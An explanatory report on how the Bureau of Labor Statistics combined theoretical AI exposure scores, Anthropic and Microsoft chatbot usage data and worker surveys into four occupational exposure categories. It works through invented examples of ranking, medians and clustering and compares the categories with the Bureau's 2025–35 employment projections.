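The researchers matched Copilot conversations to O\*NET's intermediate work activities instead of its tasks, once for what the user wanted to accomplish and once for what the AI did. If someone asks for help with a computer fault and Copilot suggests fixes, the user's goal is to resolve a computer problem, while the AI's action is to advise someone on using technology. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets had no activities in common.

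To match a conversation to O\*NET activities, GPT-4o first summarizes the user's goal and the AI's action in the style of those activities, with four rewordings of each. Software then sorts all 332 activities by their similarity to these summaries. GPT-4o goes through the sorted list 20 activities at a time and decides whether each one matches. The average conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's.

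For each occupation, the researchers then calculate:

score = sum over its activities of (coverage × completion × scope × weight)

- **Coverage** is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05 percent of the recorded activity, and 0 otherwise. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, that is the equivalent of about 50 conversations.
- **Completion** is the share of the activity's conversations in which the AI finished what the user asked for, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.
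- **Scope** is the share of those conversations in which the AI showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, as judged by GPT-4o.
- **Weight** is the activity's share of the occupation's work, estimated from O\*NET ratings of how important and relevant each task is. One extra point on the five-point importance scale doubles a task's weight.

The table shows the calculation for the user's side of an invented occupation, a returns clerk.

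| Activity | Coverage | Completion | Scope | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' questions | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Keep records | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Pack and ship goods | 0 | – | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | | | **0.39** |

The researchers repeat the calculation for the AI's actions, leaving out tasks that require touching or moving things, which a text chatbot can help with but cannot do. If the clerk scored 0.29 on this second calculation, the final score would be 0.34, the average of the two scores.

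Coverage affects the ranking most, and a ranking based on coverage alone is close to the final one. But completion and scope make a large difference to some occupations. They move customer service representatives from 35th to 7th and telemarketers from 69th to 8th, because Copilot did well at communication. Graphic designers drop from the top 3 percent to around the middle, because Copilot often failed at visual work in 2024. The researchers note that newer tools may do better.

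Interpreters and translators, writers, mathematicians and customer service representatives are among the ten highest-scoring occupations. Among broader groups, media and communication workers average 0.38, while forest and conservation workers average 0.03. The scores correlate fairly strongly with the human ratings of Eloundou and colleagues (0.73), but only weakly with wages (0.13). Earlier studies found a stronger link with wages, which the researchers attribute partly to those studies counting every occupation equally. Sales and office jobs have high scores and employ many people on fairly low pay, so the link weakens when larger occupations count for more.

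The size of the scores means little because it depends on how much usage an activity needs to count as covered. Tomlinson and colleagues show that almost nobody works in an occupation with half of its work represented in the data when the threshold is 1 percent of usage, but almost everybody does when it is 0.01 percent. The order of occupations changes much less with the threshold.

### How reliable the labels are

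Three of the Microsoft researchers checked the activity labels by hand in 195 conversations. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the conversations set aside for the final test, the researchers had a moderate kappa of about 0.51 with one another and 0.40 with GPT-4o. Much of the disagreement comes from O\*NET's overlapping categories, because a conversation can often be classified as either, say, gathering information or maintaining knowledge.

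The completion labels are weaker. In a separate test that Tomlinson and colleagues cite, the LLM's kappa with human raters was 0.29 and 0.12, and the kappa between the humans was only 0.25. However, activities that the LLM marked as completed more often also received a larger share of thumbs up, with a correlation above 0.75. The labels are therefore unreliable for single conversations but seem to give reasonable averages for an activity. The scope labels have the least support. People and the LLM agreed only slightly on some parts of the test, and scope is an odd thing to ask a rater to judge, since they have to infer from one conversation everything an AI could do with the same ability.

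### One conversation through both methods

Suppose a shop owner gets an angry e-mail from a customer whose order arrived broken. The owner pastes it into a chatbot, asks for a polite reply offering a refund, reads the draft and asks for a shorter one.

With Anthropic's method, Claude might follow the tree to the customer service representatives' task of resolving complaints. The conversation stays in the data because it is about work, and it counts as augmentation because of the request for a shorter draft. If Eloundou and colleagues rated the task as not exposed, the conversation has no effect. Otherwise it adds one use to the task's total, and the task counts as covered if that total is high enough. If the shop's website had instead sent the complaint to Claude through the API and emailed the reply automatically, the work would count as automation, which has twice the weight of augmentation.

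With Microsoft's method, GPT-4o might match the owner's goal to the activity "Respond to customer problems or inquiries" and the chatbot's action to "Edit written materials or documents". GPT-4o-mini would probably mark the request as completed. For scope, GPT-4o would estimate how much of the work of responding to customers, across all occupations that do it, an AI could help with if it could only draft replies like this one. These results affect the score of every occupation that includes either activity.

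So the same conversation counts toward one task, or a few with nearly the same wording, in Anthropic's data and toward a wide range of occupations in Microsoft's. It affects the score of the shop owner's own occupation only if O\*NET lists the same task or activity for that occupation.

### What the records leave out

Neither company's records show whether the work was paid. Anthropic's researchers keep only work-related use, but a request to plan a budget can look much the same whether it comes from a bookkeeper or a choir's volunteer treasurer. Tomlinson and colleagues do not limit their data to paid work, and they exclude a conversation only if it resembles no work activity.

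Each set of records also covers only one company's products, so neither includes a translator's use of specialist translation software or a lawyer's use of another company's legal research tool. The uses recorded also depend on who chooses each product. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37 percent of the Claude conversations that Handa and colleagues studied, whereas Copilot users mostly wanted to find information or communicate. Handa and colleagues excluded business accounts, and the Copilot data come from the free public version. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies Microsoft's method to Copilot Chat for workplaces, which is closer to the use that interests the Bureau, but the Bureau's table uses the older scores from the public chatbot.

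BLS warns that the records may overrepresent early adopters. If early adopters also use AI the most inventively, a task can count as covered long before most workers in the occupation would think of using AI for it.

Anthropic and Microsoft also sell the products they are measuring. The Microsoft researchers disclose that they all worked for the company at the time. Both companies have published their scores, so anyone can check the later arithmetic, but the conversations are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the matching. The findings are not especially flattering, since Anthropic mainly reports that actual use falls far short of what is possible, and Microsoft's researchers report where Copilot did badly. Even so, the lack of outside checks on the matching is a weakness in a source for official statistics.

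There is a more basic problem, which economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt and Harvard describe with a formula. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, point out that the number of conversations about a task is the product of three things:

conversations = amount of the task in the economy × share of it done with AI × conversations needed each time

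Suppose 10,000 people do one task, 10 percent of them use AI for it, and each user has six conversations, for a total of 6,000. If 1,000 people do a second task, 80 percent of them use AI for it, and each user has two conversations, the total is 1,600. The first task has almost four times as many conversations, but people who do the second are eight times as likely to use AI for it.

The thresholds in the Anthropic and Microsoft scores reduce this distortion, because extra conversations don't add to coverage once a task or activity has passed the minimum. But a task that few people do may fall short of the minimum even if everyone who does it uses AI. Anthropic's method is more likely to miss such tasks than Microsoft's, which pools similar work from many occupations.

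### Asking workers whether they use AI

Unlike chatbot records, a survey can identify each person's occupation and include people who don't use AI. In a late 2023 survey that Handa and colleagues cite, half of the workers in exposed occupations in Denmark had used ChatGPT.

Bick and colleagues provide much more detail for the United States, using the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 in each round. Their results cover 14,655 employed respondents across four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. The respondents come from a commercial panel that people join online, so they are not a random sample. The researchers set targets for characteristics such as age, education and income, and weight the answers to match official statistics. In an earlier comparison, the survey's figures for ChatGPT use were close to those from a survey that recruited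 people from randomly chosen addresses.

Respondents type in their job title, and software matches it to an occupation. They then read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and answer "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The researchers show each respondent the ten detailed work activities that appear most important in that occupation, based on O\*NET's ratings. Respondents mark the activities they do, 4.7 on average, and those who use AI then mark which of these they regularly use it for.

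In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues describe its use as "widespread but shallow". Across all four survey rounds, over four-fifths of occupations had more than 20 percent of their workers using it, but only about 40 percent of occupations had more than half. Use for particular activities was lower. Fewer than 3 percent of activities had more than half of the people who do them using AI, and no activity had more than 70 percent.

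Computer and information research scientists (87 percent), information security analysts (85 percent), and network and computer systems administrators (82 percent) had the highest rates. Animal caretakers (5 percent) and receptionists (8 percent) had the lowest. The activities people most often used AI for were reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports, at about 61 percent each. Nobody in the sample reported using it to drive trucks or to collect specimens from patients.

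Some of these rates are based on very few people, because the researchers report any occupation with at least 20 respondents. With 20 respondents and a rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. Small samples may help explain a few surprising results, such as the 61 percent of construction equipment operators who said they used AI. The overall ranking of occupations is more stable, with correlations of about 0.8 between the November 2025 round and each of the others.

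Respondents also can't report AI use they don't know about. Someone whose e-mail program suggests the next sentence may not count that as using AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

### Where the survey and the records disagree

The table compares the survey with the two usage scores for some of the occupations that can be compared. Each Microsoft figure is an average for the wider group that contains the occupation. The three columns have different units, so only the order of occupations within each column can be compared.

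| Occupation | Anthropic: coverage of work | Microsoft: average score of the wider group | Bick and colleagues: workers who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | 0.29 | 81.2% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | 0.33 | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% | 0.25 | 26.7% |
| Receptionists | – | 0.33 | 7.6% |
| Animal caretakers | – | 0.24 | 5.3% |
| Chief executives | – | 0.11 | 79.7% |

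All three sources rank computer work high and much physical work low. Cooks and dishwashers score zero in Anthropic's data, building cleaners are near the bottom of Microsoft's, and in the survey only 11 to 14 percent of fast food workers, housekeepers and janitors said they use AI.

The largest disagreements are in clerical work. Customer service representatives are near the top of both usage scores, but fewer than a third say they use AI. The theoretical scores also overestimate use. Using the broadest version of the Eloundou ratings, Bick and colleagues predicted that 61 percent of representatives and 54 percent of receptionists would report using AI. They suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technology skills or less reason to try AI, and that rules about confidential data may stop them.

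Another explanation is that some of the AI in customer service works without the representatives using it. Massenkoff and McCrory report that these workers' main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic, which comes from software. If a company's AI system answers half of its customers' messages and the representatives answer the rest as before, they can truthfully say in a survey that they don't use AI, even though the AI's work would appear in Anthropic's data. Worker surveys detect augmentation well but can easily miss automation, and both matter to someone considering a career in customer service. The available figures don't show how much of the gap comes from automation and how much from shop owners and others who do similar work under a different job title.

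The figure for animal caretakers is easier to doubt. Their group has the same Microsoft score as secretaries and administrative assistants, yet only about one caretaker in 20 uses AI at work. Some of the recorded use may come from people asking a free chatbot about their own pets, or from activities that caretakers share with many other occupations, such as answering customers' questions.

Chief executives show the opposite pattern. Almost 80 percent use AI, but top executives as a group score only 0.11 with Microsoft's method. That group also includes general and operations managers, who are far more numerous, so the two figures cover somewhat different people. The way LLMs label conversations probably matters too, because an executive's request to tighten a reorganization plan looks like editing. In the survey, directing an organization's operations accounts for 4 percent of AI use, more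 than any other activity. In the Copilot data, its share rounds to zero.

Bick and colleagues argue that, throughout the chatbot data, conversations can be matched to activities that O\*NET doesn't list for the user's occupation. O\*NET often describes work by its purpose, while a conversation usually shows only the immediate step. If an economics professor asks for help analyzing data, the matching O\*NET activity is researching topics in an area of expertise. An LLM classifying the conversation without the user's occupation may instead choose an activity about analyzing data to find trends, which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors. In data from OpenAI, 15 percent of ChatGPT use was for editing written material, an activity that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4 percent of workers. In the Copilot data, 23 percent of use was for gathering information.

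As a result, the sources correlate weakly when Bick and colleagues compare each activity's share of total AI use. The correlation is 0.34 between Claude and the survey, 0.10 between Copilot and the survey, and 0.08 between Claude and Copilot. The researchers conclude that occupation scores built from chatbot data are likely to be inaccurate, and they list Massenkoff and McCrory's work among the studies affected.

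That criticism is only partly fair to the Bureau's two sources. A few very large activities, such as gathering information, account for most of the disagreement in shares. When the researchers compare only how the activities rank, the correlations rise to 0.57 between the survey and Claude, 0.35 between the survey and Copilot, and 0.62 between Claude and Copilot. Both usage scores apply a threshold instead of using the shares directly, so an activity with 23 percent of use gets no more credit for coverage than one with 1 percent. The comparison also uses Claude data that Anthropic released in March 2025, before it collected the data behind the Bureau's source. But a threshold does not correct conversations assigned to the wrong activity. If the professor's request is misclassified, another occupation gets the credit instead of professors.

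The survey also provides a test of the theoretical scores. The oldest, by Felten and colleagues, follows actual AI use most closely, with a correlation of 0.73 across occupations. With GPT-4's ratings, the broadest version of the Eloundou score (E1 + E2) reaches 0.70, and the narrowest (E1 alone) 0.21. A pre-ChatGPT score based on abilities thus predicts who uses AI at least as well as a detailed rating of tasks. This may be because it mainly separates thinking and perceiving from physical work, a division that explains much of who uses AI so far. Bick and colleagues note that a 2024 survey of German workers by Lindenlaub and colleagues also found that exposure scores predict AI use only moderately well.

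Occupation accounts for less than 20 percent of the variation in whether people in the survey use AI at work, so even a perfect score for each occupation would be a poor guide to a particular worker's use. Within an occupation, some people use AI for many of their activities and others for none, and age, sex, race and education explain very little of this difference. Among people who use AI at work, those who had started at least six months earlier used it for 0.4 more activities on average than newer users in similar jobs. Part of that gap may reflect who chose to start early. If experience also increases use, as Bick and colleagues think, use will spread within occupations even if AI stops improving.

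Newer evidence of both kinds is starting to appear. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) separates conversations from API traffic month by month and gives the first results from a survey, begun that April, about how people think AI is changing their work.

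## How five scores become four categories

The five measures have different units and cover different lists of occupations, so an average of the raw scores would mean little. The Bureau instead converted the scores to ranks, reduced each occupation's ranks to one number for theoretical exposure and one for observed exposure, and grouped the occupations by those two numbers. The arithmetic can be worked by hand for an invented occupation, the booking assistant.

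### One list of occupations

BLS first mapped each source's results to the occupation list used in its projections, which follows the 2018 SOC. Tomlinson and colleagues used the 2018 codes, but the scores of Felten and colleagues use the 2010 version. Where the 2018 version splits one 2010 occupation into two, both have to be given the same score. Where it merges two occupations, their scores have to be combined.

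The Bureau's methodology page doesn't explain how it handled these cases. Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared two methods for moving exposure scores to the Census Bureau's occupation codes. One was to average the scores of all the occupations that feed into a new code, and the other was to break the old occupations into O\*NET tasks and rebuild the new ones from those. They checked both against exposure scores calculated directly for the new occupations from Felten and colleagues' ability scores. The simple average came closer. If the Bureau also averaged, this step probably did little harm, although the test covered only one measure.

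### From scores to ranks

The Bureau then gave each occupation a percentile rank within each source, equal to the share of occupations with lower scores. Tied occupations all get the lowest position in the tie, so five occupations with scores of 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.5 would rank at 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8.

This rule matters most for Anthropic's measure, on which occupations employing 30 percent of workers score zero. If those occupations also make up 30 percent of all occupations, they all rank at 0, and the occupation with the lowest score above zero ranks at 0.30. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that a task needs at least 100 recorded uses to count, about 0.0025 percent of the traffic. An occupation could therefore jump from 0 to 0.30 because one task went from 99 uses to 100. A common alternative gives tied occupations the average of their positions, here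 0.15, which would halve the jump.

Ties also occur at the top. On the broadest version of the Eloundou score, GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed. If all 86 were among 800 ranked occupations, each would rank at 714 ÷ 800 = 0.89, even though no occupation had a higher score.

Converting scores to ranks shrinks some differences between occupations and enlarges others. Computer programmers and data entry keyers are 7.4 percentage points apart in Anthropic's coverage, but they are first and third, so their ranks differ by less than 0.003. Differences grow where many occupations have similar scores. If 80 of 800 occupations score between 0.30 and 0.32, a 0.02 difference in score becomes a 0.10 difference in rank.

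In return, the Bureau avoids most of the dispute over how high exposure is overall. Mouchel and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an index in which seven LLMs rated the 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks in O\*NET. The average task score ranged from 0.26 to 0.47 across four versions of the index, which differed in what information the models received and how the researchers combined the ratings. But every version ranked occupations similarly to Anthropic's data, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, and so did the Eloundou ratings.

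### Six Eloundou ranks become one

The Bureau ranked the occupations on each of the six Eloundou scores, three from human raters and three from GPT-4, and took the median. Suppose the booking assistant's six ranks are 0.85, 0.89, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94. With an even number of values, the median is halfway between the middle two, so the result is 0.91. (The Bureau's description leaves open whether it then ranked these medians again. The example assumes that it did not.)

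Using the Eloundou ratings, Mouchel and colleagues counted 5.5 million US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 when tasks that need added software got no credit, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no evidence about AI can settle which amount of credit is right, because the choice depends on how much unrealized potential should count as exposure today.

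By taking the median, the Bureau avoided picking a version, but its results still depend on how much credit the scores give. Two of the six scores give no credit, two give half and two give full credit, so the middle ranks will usually reflect something like half credit. The amount of credit can also change the order of occupations. The version of Mouchel and colleagues' index that they fitted to Claude usage ranked occupations in nearly the same order as the Eloundou ratings when both gave half credit, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With no credit, the correlation fell to 0.54.

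### Filling in missing ranks

Some of the sources leave out occupations. Felten and colleagues, for example, scored 774, while the BLS list has 831. With five sources, 831 occupations could have 4,155 ranks in total. BLS obtained 3,944 of them from the sources and imputed the other 211, which were spread across 75 occupations.

Only 5 percent of the ranks are predictions, but they are concentrated in 75 occupations, 9 percent of the total. These occupations lacked 211 ranks altogether, an average of 2.8 out of five. At least 21 of them must have lacked three or more, so most of the ranks behind their categories are predictions. If only 20 had lacked that many, the total could not have exceeded 210, with those 20 lacking all five ranks and the other 55 lacking two each.

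The Bureau predicted a missing rank from the occupation's ranks in the other sources and from its two-digit SOC major group. It doesn't give the formula. A simple method would be to take the other office and administrative support occupations whose known ranks are similar to the booking assistant's, and average their ranks in the source that has no figure for booking assistants. Since the prediction assumes that the occupation follows the usual pattern, it adds no new evidence, and it can make the sources look more consistent than they are. If an occupation were missing from both usage measures, its "observed" number would be based entirely on predictions.

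The main alternative is to drop occupations with missing scores. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) did this when it compared several exposure measures, and only 332 occupations were left because one measure used an occupation list from 1990. That may be acceptable in a research paper, but a career table missing most occupations would be of little use, so imputing 5 percent of the ranks seems the better choice.

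### Two medians

Suppose the booking assistant's five ranks are 0.62 from Felten and colleagues, 0.91 from Eloundou and colleagues, 0.88 from Eisfeldt and colleagues, 0.97 from Anthropic's usage data and 0.71 from Microsoft's. The Bureau took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ones.

| Calculation | Ranks in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou's six scores | 0.85, 0.89, 0.90, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.91 |
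| Theoretical: Felten, Eisfeldt, Eloundou | 0.62, 0.88, 0.91 | **0.88** |
| Observed: Microsoft, Anthropic | 0.71, 0.97 | **0.84** |

One odd value normally has little effect on a median. If Felten and colleagues had ranked the booking assistant at 0.10, the theoretical median would still be 0.88. But the observed median is the mean of only two values, so one odd value can change it a lot. If the Anthropic rank were 0 because no task had quite enough recorded use, it would fall from 0.84 to 0.355.

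The observed number also doesn't show how much the two companies' data disagree. The booking assistant gets 0.84 from ranks of 0.97 and 0.71, but another occupation could get 0.84 from two ranks of 0.84. The second result would be much better supported because the two ranks agree.

### Sorting the occupations into four groups

Each occupation is now a point on a chart, with its theoretical number on one axis and its observed number on the other. The booking assistant is at (0.88, 0.84). A clustering algorithm is a procedure that sorts points into groups so that points in the same group are close together. Take the booking assistant and eight other invented occupations:

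| Occupation | Theoretical | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| G | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Booking assistant | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| H | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Without G, four groups are easy to see: A and B, C and D, E and F, and the booking assistant with H. They could be called low, moderate, high and very high. G lies between the last two groups, and its category depends on the method.

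One widely used method, k-means, gives each group a center, the average of its points. It assigns every point to the nearest center, recalculates the centers, and repeats both steps until no point changes groups. The center of E and F is (0.69, 0.65), and that of the booking assistant and H is (0.92, 0.88). G is 0.16 from the first center and 0.17 from the second, so it joins E and F in the high group. That moves the group's center to about (0.73, 0.69), even closer to G, and the procedure stops.

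Another common method starts with every occupation in its own group and keeps joining the two groups whose nearest members are closest, until four groups remain. G is 0.11 from the booking assistant and 0.14 from F, so it ends up in the very high group. Both methods are reasonable, but they put G in different categories for the same work.

BLS writes only that it used "a clustering algorithm". Its methodology page does not name the algorithm, define distance between occupations or explain why there are four groups.

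Clustering is most convincing when the points form separate clumps, and the Bureau's points probably don't. Ranking spreads the occupations in each source evenly from 0 to 1, apart from ties, so it removes most of the gaps that an algorithm might have found in the original scores. The medians may bring back some clumping, and the tied zeros may create a real clump at the bottom. Elsewhere the algorithm is probably dividing a fairly continuous spread of occupations, which would make the boundary between high and very high mostly a convention. TechInformed's count of 206 very high occupations, two short of an exact quarter, is consistent with a continuous spread.

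The four labels also combine the two dimensions, so occupations can fall into the same category for different reasons. With the k-means centers from the example, an occupation at (0.90, 0.30) and one at (0.30, 0.90) would both be nearest to the high group. In the first, AI could help with much of the work, but little of that use appears in the usage records. In the second, people use AI for similar activities, although AI could do little of the work according to the theoretical measures. A career counselor would want to discuss these two occupations very differently.

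### How much the five sources overlap

Five sources give better evidence than one only if their errors are at least partly independent. Three of the Bureau's five sources depend on the work of Eloundou and colleagues. The first is their own set of ratings, the second is a set by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who used the same rubric, and the third is Anthropic's usage measure, which counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed.

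On the theoretical side, the overlap leaves Felten and colleagues' rank with little influence, because the median of three numbers always lies between any two of them. The booking assistant ranks 0.88 and 0.91 on the two measures with the shared rubric, so its theoretical number must fall in that range, whatever its Felten rank. The Felten rank matters a lot only when the other two are far apart. If those were 0.50 and 0.90, a Felten rank of 0.70 would set the median at 0.70. A mean would always depend on all three ranks, and would put the booking assistant at 0.80 instead of 0.88.

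The median works well when the outlying value is likely to be a mistake. Here that value may differ because it comes from the only theoretical measure with a different method. The Bureau could have combined the two related measures first, as it did with the six Eloundou scores, and then averaged the result with the Felten rank. That would give (0.895 + 0.62) ÷ 2, or about 0.76, but it would also give a lot of weight to a survey from before ChatGPT.

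For most occupations the choice matters less than this example suggests. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between the Felten score and an LLM exposure score based on the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Even so, an occupation's two ranks typically differ by about 16 percentile points, which would be more than half the width of a category if the four categories were equal bands. For ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average squared difference is (1 − 0.85) ÷ 6 = 0.025, and its square root is 0.16.

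On the observed side, Anthropic's filter guarantees some agreement with the Eloundou ratings. Mouchel and colleagues tested how well those ratings separate tasks with recorded Claude use from tasks without it. In pairs with one task of each kind, the ratings ranked the task with recorded use higher about 77 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Among tasks that had passed the filter, the figure was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This is partly because those tasks can only be rated 0.5 or 1, but the researchers' own ratings still reached 60 to 64 percent when rounded to the same coarse scale.

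Little Claude usage falls on tasks rated as unexposed, so the Eloundou ratings seem good at identifying work for which people hardly use Claude, such as physical labor. They seem poor at predicting which of the remaining tasks people use it for. Agreement between the Bureau's two dimensions is therefore stronger evidence that roofers have low exposure than that office occupations are ranked correctly.

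The filter's result also depends on whose ratings it uses. Of the tasks that count as used in Anthropic's data, the index by Mouchel and colleagues rates 12 or 24 percent as unexposed, depending on the version. If Anthropic had filtered with those ratings instead, these tasks would have added nothing to any occupation's score. Many of them include some drafting or record keeping but consist mostly of other work, so people can use Claude for part of the task without halving the time it takes.

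Some evidence also suggests that sharing a rubric is less of a problem than it sounds. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) used an AI model to rate occupations with completely different prompts, and the results still correlated highly with the Eloundou scores. The paper presents this as support for using AI raters. The result does suggest that the general pattern doesn't depend on the wording of one rubric, but AI raters could share wrong assumptions about a job whatever the prompt.

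*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) helps with that second worry. It recalculates a single exposure index separately with each LLM's ratings and compares the results with older measures. Depending on the LLM, the rank correlation was 0.76 to 0.83 with the human-rated Felten score and 0.74 to 0.78 with the human-rated version of the Eloundou score. LLM and human raters thus broadly agree on which occupations are more exposed, but these correlations are lower than the 0.85 above, so results for individual occupations can differ even more.

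Microsoft's measure uses none of the Eloundou ratings, and it supplies half of the observed number. A worker survey would be even more independent, because it relies on neither a rubric nor chatbot records. The current version of the survey paper by Bick and colleagues is dated August 25, 2026, two days before the Bureau published its table, so it came too late to use. With a third observed source, the median would also be the middle score rather than the average of two. If a survey had ranked the booking assistant at 0.60, the observed number would be the median of 0.60, 0.71 and 0.97, which is 0.71.

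### How easily an occupation could change category

That difference would be enough to move the booking assistant from the very high group to the high group. At (0.88, 0.71), it would be 0.15 from the center of the high group in the k-means example and 0.17 from the center of the very high group. Its theoretical evidence and Microsoft rank would not have changed.

The Bureau acknowledges that the categories depend on its sources and on how it matched occupation lists, filled in missing ranks, and normalized and grouped the results. It does not report testing how many occupations would change category under different choices. Researchers who have run such tests on their own indices find that the overall ranking stays fairly stable, though some occupations move far up or down it.

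The version of Mouchel and colleagues' index fitted to Claude usage has a rank correlation of 0.91 with the Eloundou ratings across 923 occupations, but some occupations' scores changed considerably. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. The newer index uses different models, a rubric written for 2026 and more information about each job, so these changes can't be attributed to any single choice.

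Changes within the index also had large effects. With equal weights for all seven models and only a basic description of each task, 69.0 million workers were in occupations scoring above 0.5. When the models also received news and research passages, facts about working conditions, and instructions to identify what takes up most of the time in a task, the number fell to 39.0 million. Weighting the models to match recorded Claude use reduced it further, to 30.1 million. Because 92 percent of tasks had no recorded use, this last step favored whichever model gave the lowest ratings, and one model received half of the total weight.

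The Bureau avoids that problem by keeping observed use as a separate dimension and using ranks, but Claude usage probably still pulls its observed ranks toward better-paid work. Fitting the index to Claude usage cut the average exposure of the lowest-paid fifth of workers by about a third, from 0.127 to 0.086, but that of the highest-paid fifth by only about 15 percent, from 0.493 to 0.418. Mouchel and colleagues attribute this difference to the kinds of work that Claude's users do, and recommend the unfitted version for describing what AI can do. Microsoft's scores should offset some of the pull toward better-paid work in the Bureau's ranks, since they are only weakly related to wages.

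Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that the many measures of exposure and usage "do not entirely agree". Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* argues that public institutions should therefore state the uncertainty explicitly. The Bureau does so in general terms, but a general warning applies equally to an occupation in the middle of its group and to one like G. The Bureau could repeat the grouping with a few other algorithms, with means in place of medians, and with each source left out in turn, and mark the occupations whose category changes. This would take very little computing, since there are 831 points with two numbers each.

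## Where occupations fall and what the Bureau projects for them

TechInformed counted 206 occupations with very high exposure, which leaves 625 in the other three categories. These are counts of occupations, not workers, and occupations differ greatly in size. The Bureau's projections imply about 4.7 million home health and personal care aides and about 1.7 million software developers, but each occupation is one row in the table. The very high category contains roughly a quarter of occupations, but it could employ much more or much less than a quarter of workers.

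### The top and bottom of the table

The very high category includes customer service representatives, web developers and personal financial advisors, according to Nordqvist's *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (2026) in Market Business News. The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026) also lists software developers, data scientists, management analysts, financial managers and human resources specialists. It reports that more than 100 of the 206 occupations in the category have median pay of at least $75,000 a year and that BLS expects them to grow.

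Nordqvist lists firefighters, dental hygienists, and maids and housekeeping cleaners in the low category. The News International also places physician assistants and optometrists at the low end, so low exposure does not imply low pay or little schooling. All five occupations require a person to be physically present.

Nordqvist points out that most of the underlying measures are about language models, so the categories reflect exposure to AI software more than to robots. Housekeepers have low exposure because a chatbot cannot make a bed. The rating does not cover whether a machine could learn to make one.

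Both articles take their examples from the two ends of the scale. This is safer because a different clustering method could put an occupation near a category boundary in the neighboring category.

### Categories and projections side by side

BLS projects that total employment will grow 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. It grew 10.9 percent in the previous decade. The projected 3.5 percent is the benchmark for judging any single occupation's growth.

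The table gives the projected change for ten occupations and the Bureau's reason for each. A dash means that TechInformed, Nordqvist and The News International give no category for the occupation.

| Occupation | Exposure category | Projected change, 2025–35 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | Very high | +34.6% | Businesses need people to develop and use AI and other digital tools |
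| Software developers | Very high | About +10% (174,700 jobs) | Growth in AI, robotics and connected devices; demand for security software |
| Web developers | Very high | Nearly +4% | For computer occupations as a group: the spread of digital tools and AI |
| Customer service representatives | Very high | −5% (141,800 jobs) | Better speech and language processing and AI let computers handle more interactions |
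| Data entry keyers | – | −26% | AI, machine learning, mobile data capture and optical character recognition replace the work |
| Word processors and typists | – | −34% | Other workers take over the work; machine learning automates it |
| Home health and personal care aides | – | +18% (847,300 jobs) | An aging population and more demand for care at home |
| Electricians | – | +9% (75,900 jobs) | Rising demand for electricity, including from AI and data centers |
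| Restaurant cooks | – | +12.1% | – |
| Food preparation workers | – | −3% | Businesses buy more ingredients that are already washed, cut or seasoned |

The Bureau projects that employment in the four occupations with very high exposure will change by amounts ranging from a 5 percent decline to growth of almost 35 percent. A reader could not tell from the category alone how the four rank or which one is projected to shrink.

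The missing categories are easier to guess for some occupations than for others. Data entry keyers have the third-highest score on Anthropic's usage measure, so a low rating would be surprising. For skilled trades, Nordqvist cites the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, which compared seven exposure measures and found strong agreement that plumbers have minimal exposure. It found less agreement about highly exposed occupations.

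The steepest declines also have causes older than ChatGPT. According to TechInformed, BLS projects that employment will fall nearly 28 percent for telephone operators and 26 percent for switchboard operators, because companies are moving to automated phone systems. Workers employed as word processors are losing work partly because their colleagues do their own typing. Optical character recognition, which turns images of text into editable text, does some of the work of data entry keyers. AI therefore does not account for the whole decline in these occupations, and the published figures do not separate its share.

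The Bureau projects that the number of food preparation workers will fall because restaurants and shops buy pre-chopped lettuce. Even an accurate AI exposure score could not predict this decline.

AI also creates work in occupations whose tasks it cannot do. Electricians are the clearest example, because they are needed to wire data centers and extend the power grid. BLS expects utilities to grow 9.8 percent, faster than any other major industry sector, partly because of AI's power needs. It expects employment in data processing, web hosting and related computing services to rise 25.1 percent, or 120,400 jobs. Exposure scores don't measure demand that comes from AI spending elsewhere in the economy.

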